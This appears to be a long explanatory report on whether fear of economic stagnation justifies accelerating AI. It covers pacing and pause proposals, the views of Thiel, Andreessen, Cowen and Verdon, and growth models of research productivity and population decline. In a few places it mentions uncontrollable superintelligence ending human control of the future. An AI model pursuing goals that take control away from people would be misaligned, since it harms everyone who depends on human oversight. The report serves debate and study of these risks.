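# Stagnation risk as an argument for accelerating AI development

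## The argument and the terms it uses

Stagnation risk is the possibility that technology and living standards stop improving, or nearly stop, and stay that way for a long time. Some people cite it as a reason to develop AI faster. They argue that without transformative AI, humanity faces stagnation or slow decline, so slowing AI down would sacrifice progress and may itself be dangerous. Transformative AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work, including research, and can therefore change how fast the economy grows. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

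Accelerationists and some longtermists use the argument. Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and some of them fear a civilization that survives for a very long time without achieving much. Many other longtermists draw the opposite conclusion because they think AI could end humanity's future.

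The popular version of the stagnation claim dates from 2011. In *The great stagnation*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2011) argued that the United States had used up the "low-hanging fruit" of free land, immigrant labor and powerful new technologies, and had reached a technological plateau. In October of that year, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel published "The End of the Future" in National Review. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* summarised the essay at the time as arguing that flat incomes suggest innovation has stalled, and that without innovation growth slows to a crawl. Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, later became a prominent advocate of AI as the way out of stagnation. Longtermist philosophers had meanwhile been asking how much delay in technology is worth accepting for the sake of safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,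 Bostrom (2026) recalls his 2003 result that even very long delays can in theory be the best choice if they lower existential risk.

Both lines of thought came up in the disputes over pausing AI that began in 2023. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate that year among longtermists, forecasters and activists. All of them thought AI was dangerous, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. Critics of a pause raised lost growth and lost cures as objections, and worried that a pause might never end.

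In September 2026 the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, became a mainstream political question. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a more deliberate pace, that Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for a public say or federal oversight, and that President Trump replied that whoever wins AI wins. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms as a commitment to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

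### The five premises

People seldom state the whole argument in one place. Written out, it has five premises, and each has its own dispute.

1. Without transformative AI, growth slows towards zero or reverses. Much of the case rests on research productivity, the technological progress that a given amount of research effort yields. If it keeps falling, and the number of researchers stops rising, progress fades. Critics accept much of the evidence for a slowdown and deny that it points to a stop.

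2. AI would prevent this. The dispute here is over bottlenecks, slow steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become. An AI that designs a thousand candidate drugs in a day does little for patients if each trial still takes ten years and a regulator can read only a few applications.

3. Stagnation or delay is very costly. Almost everyone grants some cost. They disagree about whose losses to count, those of people alive today or those of everyone who might ever live, and about whether a stagnant world would be a safe one.

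4. Slowing AI may turn into never building it. This is a claim about politics, and the evidence comes largely from other technologies that governments have restricted. It also raises the question of whether a later generation could lift the restriction.

5. These costs outweigh whatever safety delay buys. Here the size of the AI risk matters, and so does the speed at which research could lower it. So does the difference between a mistake that people can correct and one that they can't.

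The full conclusion follows only if all the premises are true, and the chance of that can be much lower than the chance that any one of them is. Suppose someone gives 70% each to the claims that growth would stop, that AI would restart it and that a slowdown in AI would become permanent, and treats the three as independent. The chance that all three are true is then about 34%. The argument still matters at that probability, because a one-in-three chance of losing most of the future would be very serious, and people who worry about AI catastrophe often reason from smaller probabilities. But confidence in one premise doesn't carry over to the others.

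### Stagnation, slower growth, decline and collapse

In this report, stagnation is a lasting period in which technology and income per person grow very slowly or not at all, without a sudden collapse. Slower growth is milder. Income that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while at 0.5% a year it takes about 139. Decline means that income or technical ability shrinks, perhaps so gradually that no single generation notices much. In a collapse, institutions and supply chains fail within years, and people lose abilities they had.

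There is no sharp line between slow growth and stagnation, and some of the disagreement comes from shifting between the two. Cowen and Thiel offered evidence that progress had slowed, but the first premise is a much stronger claim. The difference matters most on the time scales that longtermists care about, because an economy that sustained growth of 0.5% a year would be more than a hundred times richer after a thousand years. A longtermist who fears stagnation therefore has to show that growth would stay near zero or turn negative, while someone concerned with the next fifty years could base the argument on a milder slowdown.

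### Three versions of the argument

Three different claims go under the name of stagnation risk, and writers often run them together.

One version of the argument is that each year of delay does the same amount of harm. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, of disease, aging and other causes, many of which a superintelligence might learn to prevent. That figure is the most lives a year's delay could lose, since no new medicine would reach everybody at once and some deaths have causes that medicine can't treat. This version doesn't depend on stagnation in the strict sense. It would hold even if the economy were growing quickly without AI, as long as AI would save lives sooner.

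A different claim is that stagnation is a lasting bad state. The harm is then the gap between the lives people would have under stagnation and the lives they could have had, for as long as the stagnation lasts. Some longtermists go further and class permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They imagine a humanity that survives for 100,000 years at roughly today's level of welfare, never settles other worlds, and then dies in a supervolcanic eruption. There is no sudden disaster until the end, but humanity misses almost all of what it could have achieved. This version of the claim depends on the stagnation being permanent.

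The third claim is that stagnation raises the risk of catastrophe. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short post that credits the idea to Lewis Anslow, is named after the assumption that society will stand still if technology does. Its example is the movement against nuclear power. Demand for energy kept growing, so where the activists succeeded, the result was more coal, though they hadn't campaigned for it. A world that stops developing AI would likewise keep the disinformation and job losses that existing systems cause, without the productivity gains that might pay for remedies. The example shows that a halt can have bad side effects, but not that they are worse than what the halt prevents. The post itself treats the choice as a tradeoff between risks, with the balance open to debate.

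A five-year delay and a permanent halt need different arguments, as a small calculation shows. Suppose income per person would double every ten years with transformative AI and stay flat without it. After a five-year delay, the world reaches every level of income five years late. People are then about 29% poorer than they would have been, and that percentage never grows. Fifty years into a permanent halt, people are 32 times poorer than they would have been, and after a century they are about a thousand times poorer.

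Someone who opposes the five-year delay has to compare five years of losses with what five years of safety work would achieve, while someone who opposes the permanent halt has to show that it would be permanent. Anyone who answers a proposal for a five-year delay by citing the losses from a permanent halt has assumed the fourth premise without arguing for it. Similarly, saying that "five years is nothing on a cosmic scale" does not answer someone who doubts that the delay would end after five years.

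### Pause, pacing and licensing

Whether a delay lasts depends partly on its form. A pause is a halt, by agreement or by law, to the development of more capable AI models. In the version Astral Codex Ten describes, governments would ban models above some threshold, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and would leave smaller models alone or put them under an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a long-term moratorium on AI from measures that slow it to buy time. A moratorium would require unprecedented international cooperation, while a single government can take some of the slowing measures alone.

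Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, popularized the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. So a person can accept that never building AI would be a great loss and still want to slow its development.

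Under a licensing regime, developers need official permission to build or release advanced AI. Such a regime has no natural end date, and how much it slows development depends almost entirely on how the licensing office runs it. The office might delay each model by a few weeks, or it might demand a proof of safety that nobody knows how to supply, which would amount to a ban that no legislature voted for.

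### State risk and transition risk

The claim that a stagnant world would be dangerous relies on a distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect asteroids. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from making a change, such as launching a new technology, and the world faces it only once. Waiting doesn't add to it, and may lower it if people use the time to prepare.

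Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk every day, and it adds up. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon while continuing to run the daily risk.

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens. As an invented example, suppose the world without AI has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which adds up to about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a century. Suppose also that launching superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and, if it goes well, removes the background danger. If survival is all that counts, a ten-year wait improves the odds if it cuts the launch risk to 8%, but not if it cuts it only to 9.5%. Every serious version of the dispute requires this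 comparison between the background risk during the wait and the reduction in launch risk.

According to the EA Forum, natural risks are typically state risks, while human-made risks tend to come from transitions and make up most of the total. That would favour caution about new technology. But some human-made risks are also state risks, such as the danger from nuclear weapons, which builds up year after year. Such risks motivate the idea of a time of perils, a limited period of high existential risk that ends if civilization grows safe enough. If the world is in such a period, stagnation could leave it stuck there.

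### Whose losses count

Estimates of the harm done by delay also depend on whose interests are counted. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future. If an eighty-year-old woman dies during a ten-year delay, then on a person-affecting view she has lost whatever AI medicine might have given her, possibly centuries of life, and nothing that happens afterwards makes up for it. On an impersonal view her death is still a loss, but it matters very little compared with whether there will be any later generations.

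The yearly loss from delay therefore matters most on a person-affecting view, while permanent stagnation and extinction matter most on an impersonal one. In 2003 Bostrom took the impersonal view and reached a result that could justify enormous delays. Under many assumptions, the best choice in his 2026 models, which take the person-affecting view, is to launch superintelligence at once or after a few years, even at a high risk of disaster. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered.

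### The opposing case

People who put AI risk first think the argument compares two very unequal dangers. They reply that growth may well continue without transformative AI, and that if it fades, it will do so visibly over decades, leaving time to try something else. A superintelligence that nobody can control could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. A stagnating world could still build AI fifty years later, but humanity could not recover from extinction. On an impersonal view, even a small reduction in the probability of such an outcome is therefore worth a great deal of lost growth. This position does not require giving up AI forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban and regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, but on Bostrom's reading they still seem to favour building it after a very long delay. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense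 in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. With today's models to study, he argues, even an extra year or two of research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

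## Who says that technology has stalled and that AI is the way out

People who present AI as the cure for stagnation most often mention Peter Thiel, Tyler Cowen, Marc Andreessen and the physicist Guillaume Verdon. These four agree less than their reputations suggest. Thiel doubts that AI is strong enough to end the stagnation he describes, Cowen expected it to end anyway, and Verdon's argument hardly depends on there being one.

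### Peter Thiel

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. Put together from his essays, lectures and interviews, his case has five steps:

1. Since about 1970, technology has advanced quickly in computing and slowly almost everywhere else.
2. Fear of dangerous technology did much to cause the slowdown, because it made institutions averse to risk.
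3. Without growth, people can get ahead only by taking from each other, so politics becomes a zero-sum fight.
4. The same fear tempts people to accept a world authority that promises safety and freezes technology.
5. AI is the one field still moving, so a society that gives it up has nothing left.

In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, Thiel gave his evidence for the slowdown. In 1967, he said, "technology" meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new crops and new medicines as well as computers, and now it means computers. Travel got faster for centuries, until the Concorde retired in 2003. He also estimates that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so if science advances no faster than it did then, the average scientist achieves 99% less. This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because it assumes that total progress is as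 fast as in the decade of quantum mechanics and penicillin, and a world that kept up that pace would not be stagnant. It does suggest that progress now takes more researchers, a trend that economists have measured more carefully.

Thiel offers two explanations for the slowdown. One is that people have already found the easy ideas. The other, which he prefers, is that the culture changed and science became bureaucratic and regulated. If good ideas have become hard to find, a machine that does the work of a million researchers would supply what is missing. But if timid institutions are blocking ideas that already exist, AI will mostly produce more ideas that wait for approval. Thiel acknowledged this in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, saying that the world has had plenty of smart people and that things got stuck for other reasons.

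Thiel's main example is nuclear power. He told The Harvard Salient that India's 1974 bomb, built with reactor technology from Canada and the United States, showed how easily a civilian program could become a military one. He thinks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's real job has been to prevent proliferation, and says it has approved almost no reactor designs in nearly 50 years. But Congress set up the commission in 1974 largely because its predecessor had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the commission has since certified several new designs, including the AP1000 reactors now running in Georgia. Still, Thiel has a point that fear can slow a technology for decades even if nobody bans it.

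Thiel's evidence for the zero-sum claim is weaker. He notes that the Club of Rome's 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* encouraged people to expect a more equal society if growth slowed, and that US inequality instead rose far more after 1970 than between 1945 and 1968. But in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he blamed globalization for the rise, and said that inequality grew more under Bill Clinton than under any other president since 1945. Productivity grew unusually fast in Clinton's second term, so those years are a poor example of the effects of stagnation. The Harvard Salient's interviewer raised another objection, taken from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that rapid innovation also turns business owners and workers against capitalism by destroying their businesses and jobs.

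### The "Antichrist" lectures

Since September 2025 Thiel has given closed-door lectures on the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy, in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville. He has also published two essays on related themes with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Antichrist of the more recent essay as a kindly technocrat who talks about safety and global coordination, and cites climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping powers. In the essay, climate activists such as Greta Thunberg and AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky serve this figure without knowing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Thiel sees two possibilities, a "one-world state" or an Armageddon-style collapse if the attempt to build one fails.

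The argument doesn't depend on the theology. An authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could stop other technologies too, and no country would remain outside its reach to restart the work. This is a serious objection to a global ban, but a much weaker one to a national licensing office or a voluntary slowdown, which need no world government. Thiel replies that national regulators can have worldwide effects. He told Douthat that other countries defer to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors. China, however, has built dozens of reactors under its own regulator.

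Thiel also concedes that stagnation has been partly protective. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he said that if every technology had kept accelerating, including hypersonic weapons and small nuclear reactors, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here". He told the Hoover Institution that he is still an accelerationist and considers the slowdown a catastrophe, but that people slowed things down partly because the alternatives were frightening. Since he accepts that technology can end the world, he has to show that zero growth is the greater danger. He says it is, but gives no estimate of either risk.

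### How much Thiel expects from AI

Thiel has never been much of an AI enthusiast. In the June 2025 interview he rated AI as more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He guessed that it would be about as big as the internet was in the late 1990s, and he wasn't sure that this would end the stagnation. He says the internet didn't end it. He wanted to try AI anyway, because he saw the alternative as "total stagnation".

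He said much the same to The Spectator that December. He argued that if AI is society's only source of growth, we "would be out of our minds not to take it", though he did not think it was big enough to solve the US budget deficit. He also expected AI to replace workers more than it helps them, and thought a few large companies might capture much of the gain, so it would feel zero-sum to many people. This is a problem for his argument that growth would cure zero-sum politics, because the AI boom he describes could raise total income and still leave most people fighting over shares.

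He told Rogan that AI would be "outlawed", like many earlier innovations. He argued that computing had escaped heavy regulation because its effects mostly stay on the internet, and that AI would lose that protection once it began to act on the physical world. Two years later the White House signed a pact to press ahead with AI, so his forecast has not come true so far, at least in the United States.

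### Tyler Cowen

Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* treats the plateau as temporary, a long gap between waves of innovation, and its subtitle says that America "will (eventually) feel better". Cowen granted that the internet gives people much enjoyment and knowledge for free, but argued that it produces relatively little revenue and few jobs. By the early 2020s, with mRNA vaccines and cheap solar power, he was suggesting that the stagnation might be ending, a judgment that had little to do with AI.

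Tyler Cowen nevertheless favors going ahead with AI. In a March 2023 essay on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody can predict the effects of a technology this large, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that the United States may let China lead if it holds back. That argument does not depend on growth stopping without AI. He has also estimated that AI will probably add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, mainly because he expects slow adoption. If incomes would otherwise grow at 2% a year, they would then double in 28 years instead of 35. That would be a very large benefit over a lifetime, but far short of what people usually mean by transformative AI.

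### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the most explicit argument from stagnation of the four in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He writes that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that technology is the only one of these that can sustain growth, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and the use of natural resources faces physical and political limits. He also argues that a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum conflict and eventually collapses. In later interviews he has added that AI is arriving at the right moment, after decades of weak productivity growth and just as workforces begin to shrink.

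The manifesto doesn't adequately justify its step from technology to AI. Even if only technology can sustain growth, the advances might come from biology, energy or better institutions, so Andreessen also needs to show that these would be too slow without AI. His point about population also confuses total output with income per person. A shrinking workforce lowers total output, which matters for pensions and public debt, but it doesn't by itself lower income per person. It can do that indirectly if fewer people means fewer researchers, which is the link that growth economists study.

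Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen calls it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI that would have saved lives. This is the argument from yearly losses, not from stagnation. It depends on AI being fairly safe, because the lives AI might save have to be weighed against the chance that it kills everyone. Andreessen had dismissed that danger a few months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World", where he wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Researchers who worry about AI takeover are concerned about systems that pursue goals competently, which don't need to be alive, so the toaster comparison doesn't address their concern.

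Andreessen makes a narrower case in his lobbying. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups and treat American technological supremacy as a top political issue. Someone could accept both claims and still expect healthy growth without AI.

### Effective accelerationism

Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google, helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, online in 2022. He wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. He also founded Extropic, a company that designs AI chips.

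The movement's founding texts start from thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England had proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. Verdon and his co-writers extend the idea to life, markets and machine intelligence, each of which they say captures more usable energy than what came before and turns it into waste heat. They therefore see the growth of intelligence as something the universe favors and conclude that people should help it along. They measure a civilization's progress by how much energy it controls.

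This differs from a stagnation argument in its evidence and its values. It would be the same argument if the economy were growing at 5% a year, so no figure for research productivity or life expectancy could count against it. The founders also say they have no special loyalty to biological life, so they could count it as a success if machines replaced humanity and went on to harness whole stars. Thiel and Andreessen object to stagnation because it would leave people poorer and shorten their lives, but those people would lose everything if machines replaced them.

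The step from physics to ethics is also weak. A wildfire dissipates a lot of energy, but that is no reason to help fires spread. If the process were inevitable, regulators couldn't stop it and e/acc would have little reason to campaign. Its supporters also warn that a civilization that stops growing will decay. That is a stagnation argument, but it needs the kind of evidence that Thiel and Cowen offer, which thermodynamics doesn't provide.

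### Who claims that AI is necessary, or sufficient

| | Does growth need AI? | Would AI be enough? | Main objection to slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Yes, while other fields stay blocked | Probably not | It leads to stagnation and perhaps a world state |
| Cowen | No | It would help modestly | Nobody can predict the effects, and rivals would gain |
| Andreessen | It needs technology, and AI above all | Yes, if governments allow it | It costs lives and growth |
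| Verdon | His main argument doesn't depend on it | He argues from physics instead | It obstructs the growth of intelligence |

Only Andreessen comes close to holding both that growth would fail without AI and that AI would rescue it. Thiel is the best-known proponent of the stagnation thesis, but his views give weak support to the idea that AI is the remedy. He seems to think AI is necessary but not sufficient. If so, building it faster might add some growth without removing the obstacles he cares about most, such as drug approval and reactor licensing. His own diagnosis makes deregulating those fields at least as urgent as accelerating AI.

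### The autumn 2026 dispute over pacing

Thiel's tone hardened in 2026. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, he accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation. He lectured in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October, just after the heads of leading AI companies had publicly supported slower AI development. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes from recordings of those lectures that Politico obtained. Thiel said that Barack Obama and the pope were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and that effective altruism, a movement whose members fund and carry out much AI safety research, had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

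That put him at odds with much of the industry, including Elon Musk, who had also backed Dario Amodei's call for pacing. Amodei himself accepts much of the accelerationists' case about the harm of delay. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Some accelerationists sided with Amodei. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, a slower pace now could bring AI's benefits sooner, for instance if it prevents an accident that would provoke a ban. People who fear permanent stagnation have more reason than most to take that possibility seriously.

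### The critics

The most common objection to the claim of stagnation is that computing counts as real progress. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation*, a rejoinder on a University of Washington faculty site, argues that digital technology has changed physical industries such as logistics, farming and drug discovery, and that small advances can accumulate to transform whole systems. When Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution made a similar point about smartphones and the internet, Thiel answered that the mood in politics, culture and the economy is one of stagnation, and that young people don't expect to do better than their parents. But young people may feel poor for reasons other than slow technological progress. Thiel himself told The Spectator that house prices outran incomes because too little was built, a failure of housing policy that more inventions might not have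 fixed.

The objection works well against the claim that progress stopped, but less well against the claim that it slowed. If computing had transformed the physical economy as thoroughly as the objection implies, incomes should have grown faster. Part of the objection is also that rigid institutions and aversion to risk are to blame, which is close to Thiel's own explanation.

Critics also say that Thiel romanticizes the decades before 1970. Only fourteen Concordes ever flew for airlines, for example, at fares that few people could afford, and ordinary air travel has since become much cheaper and safer. The postwar boom may also have been exceptional, in which case slower growth afterwards is a return to normal. That possibility weakens any forecast that simply extends the decline since 1970. It doesn't show that the decline has ended, and comparisons with the 1920s or the nineteenth century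 don't rely on the postwar years.

Another criticism is that some people who make this argument stand to profit from it. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir benefits from light oversight of surveillance technology. Thiel was also an early investor in OpenAI and DeepMind, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Verdon sells AI hardware. These interests give readers a reason to check claims that rest on the speaker's own judgment, such as Thiel's claim that there is little progress outside AI, but they don't bear on whether research productivity is falling.

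A financial interest can also make an admission more credible. Thiel had money in AI when he said it might not end the stagnation, and when he gave Rogan an argument that China might restrain AI on its own, which weakens the usual case for racing. His remarks about Obama and the pope, like the criticism of his investments, concern motives. Even if both men took up AI as an issue because it is unpopular, that would not show whether slowing it leads to stagnation.

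## Why growth might slow or stop without advanced AI

Thiel's estimate that the average scientist achieves 99% less than in the 1920s is a rough version of a calculation that economists make with an equation from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory, long-run growth depends on the number of people looking for new ideas. Growth fades if that number stops rising and ends if it keeps falling.

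### The growth equation

The theory begins with a difference between ideas and most other goods. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) concludes that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. Let A stand for that stock, or technology, and S for the number of researchers. The theory assumes that

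(dA/dt)/A = c·S^λ·A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of technology, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. A lower value means that some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 3, an economy whose technology is twice as advanced needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

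Suppose technology grows at a steady rate g while the number of researchers grows at a rate n. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But S^λ rises at the rate λn, and A^(−β) falls at the rate βg. The two cancel only if λn = βg, which gives

g = λn/β

The long-run growth rate does not depend on the constant c. Better laboratories or wiser funding can raise c, which leaves everyone richer but speeds up growth only for a while.

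For example, if λ = 1, β = 3 and income per person is proportional to technology, then income grows by 0.67% a year when the number of researchers grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, income growth slows because the same number of people face ever harder problems. After t years, income is (1 + 0.02t)^(1/3) times its starting level. The growth rate halves in 50 years and income takes 350 years to double, but it never stops rising. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1% a year, income approaches a ceiling 44% above its starting level.

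| | Researchers grow by 2% a year | Number stays constant | Number shrinks by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income growth after 100 years | 0.67% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| Income after 100 years (start = 1) | 1.95 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| Income after 500 years | 28 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| Ceiling on income | None | None | 1.44 |

After a century, people in the first world are about 50% richer than people in the third, and after five centuries they are almost 20 times richer.

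### Are ideas getting harder to find?

This argument depends on β being above zero. Older growth models, including Paul Romer's Nobel-winning model, in effect set it at zero, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For most fields, they estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. They then compared this number with the rate of improvement the research achieved.

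Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, which is growth of 35% a year. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. An 18-fold rise over about four decades is growth of nearly 7% a year, and dividing that by 35% gives a β of about 0.2. Ideas got harder to find, but slowly relative to progress, because each doubling of density raised the research needed for the next one by only about 15%.

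Other fields look much worse. Research effort across the US economy has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, has been flat or falling. That implies a β of about 3. For corn and soybeans, with progress measured by yield per acre, Jones puts β at 6 or 7. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by clinical trials and scientific articles, and results by years of life saved. They again found that the same effort usually produced less and less. Jack Scannell, writing for the OECD, adds that the number of new drugs discovered per dollar has fallen dramatically. The pattern has exceptions, such as cotton, where one measure shows research productivity rising.

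Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to Germany and China and found declines in research productivity there too, according to the science blog Nintil. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) compared 1.61% annual growth from new ideas with 4.2% annual growth in research effort. The ratio is 0.38, close to the one-third implied by a β of 3.

The estimate for the whole economy is less certain than the one for chips. Formal research budgets leave out the mechanics and farmers who did much of the inventing a century ago, so research effort has probably risen less than it appears. But the estimated decline in research productivity is so large that this omission can hardly explain all of it.

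Research productivity fell throughout the twentieth century, but American incomes kept growing by about 2% a year because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the decline. The theory predicts stagnation only when that effort stops growing.

### Sources of growth that run out

In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) splits the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s into its sources. Rising education contributed 0.5 percentage points, and a larger share of people in work added 0.2. Another 0.7 points came from devoting a growing share of the economy to research, and 0.3 came from putting people and resources to better use, such as by letting women become doctors and lawyers. Population growth contributed the remaining 0.3.

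Among the sources of growth, only population growth could in principle continue forever. Years of schooling can't keep rising indefinitely, and the share of workers in research can't pass 100%. Better education also gives only a one-time boost to each researcher's productivity. Jones therefore suggests that the lasting component of growth may be about 0.3% a year. At that rate, income would take about 230 years to double. People would be about 35% richer after a century, whereas 2% annual growth would make them about seven times as rich.

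Some of the slowdown has already happened. Productivity in US private business grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6% afterwards. Manufacturing, the sector that economists measure best, slowed even more, from 1.6% to 0.4%. This is evidence against the common reply that growth only seems to have slowed because the statistics leave out the value of free digital services. Research employment has also been growing more slowly since 2002, most of all in Japan, where the rate dropped from 3.3% a year to 0.5%.

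The temporary sources may last a long time, however, so research effort could keep growing long after population stops growing. Jones notes that China and India each have as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and that few people in either country could contribute to frontier research in 1970. Women made up 4% of American inventors in 1976 and only 12% in 2020. Worldwide, roughly one person in a thousand works as a researcher. If that share rose tenfold over the next century and population stayed constant, research effort would grow by 2.3% a year. With a β of 3, this would support income growth of almost 0.8% a year. The extra researchers would probably be less talented on average, which would lower that figure.

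### What happens if population shrinks

A population stays constant if women have slightly more than two children each on average. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.25 and falling. It expected world population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, about 700 million fewer than it had projected a decade earlier. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle, expects fertility to fall faster, to about 1.8 children per woman by 2050 and 1.6 by 2100.

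In their 2025 book *After the Spike*, University of Texas at Austin economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that world population will not level off after its peak, because nothing pulls birth rates back to exactly two children per woman. Among the countries with good long-run records, they find none where lifetime births fell below 1.9 per woman and later returned to replacement. Spears has calculated that if the whole world had today's American birth rate, population would fall from about 10 billion to less than 2 billion within some 300 years. Spears and Geruso count lost discoveries among the main harms of depopulation, since fewer people would have fewer ideas for everyone else to use.

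In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) put a shrinking population into the growth equation and called the outcome the "Empty Planet". If productivity growth starts at 1% a year and population falls by 1% a year, income per person levels off 60–90% above today's while the number of people falls towards zero. If population falls by only 0.5% a year, the same formula puts the ceiling roughly 90–150% above today's income, and the economy takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway there.

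The result does not depend on the dispute over β. Even if ideas never get harder to find, income levels off at about 2.7 times today's level when the population shrinks by 1% a year. But a stable population, even a small one, keeps getting richer, however slowly. The danger therefore comes from continuing decline, and a world that shrank to 3 billion people and stayed there would avoid it.

Jones also models parents who choose how many children to have. These parents ignore the benefit that their children's ideas would bring to strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this by supporting families. But if it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy can no longer restore lasting growth, because the stock of knowledge is by then so large relative to the population that the ideas of additional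 children add little. With the paper's numbers, an economy that starts with 1% productivity growth and loses 0.5% of its population each year would take roughly 180 years to reach that point.

All these results assume that people never lose knowledge. If they do, living standards fall as the population shrinks, instead of levelling off. Jones mentions Tasmania, whose small, isolated population lost technologies over thousands of years. But Michael Kremer, the economist who drew attention to the case, thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

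Jones says that his results are not a forecast. AI might take over part of the search for ideas, or mortality might fall so far that population grows despite low birth rates. Groups that have many children might also come to make up most of the population. Other models are less bleak. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity and output can outpace a declining population if research responds strongly enough. It is unclear whether research would respond that strongly in reality, and estimates of β for the whole economy suggest that it may not.

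### How likely is stagnation?

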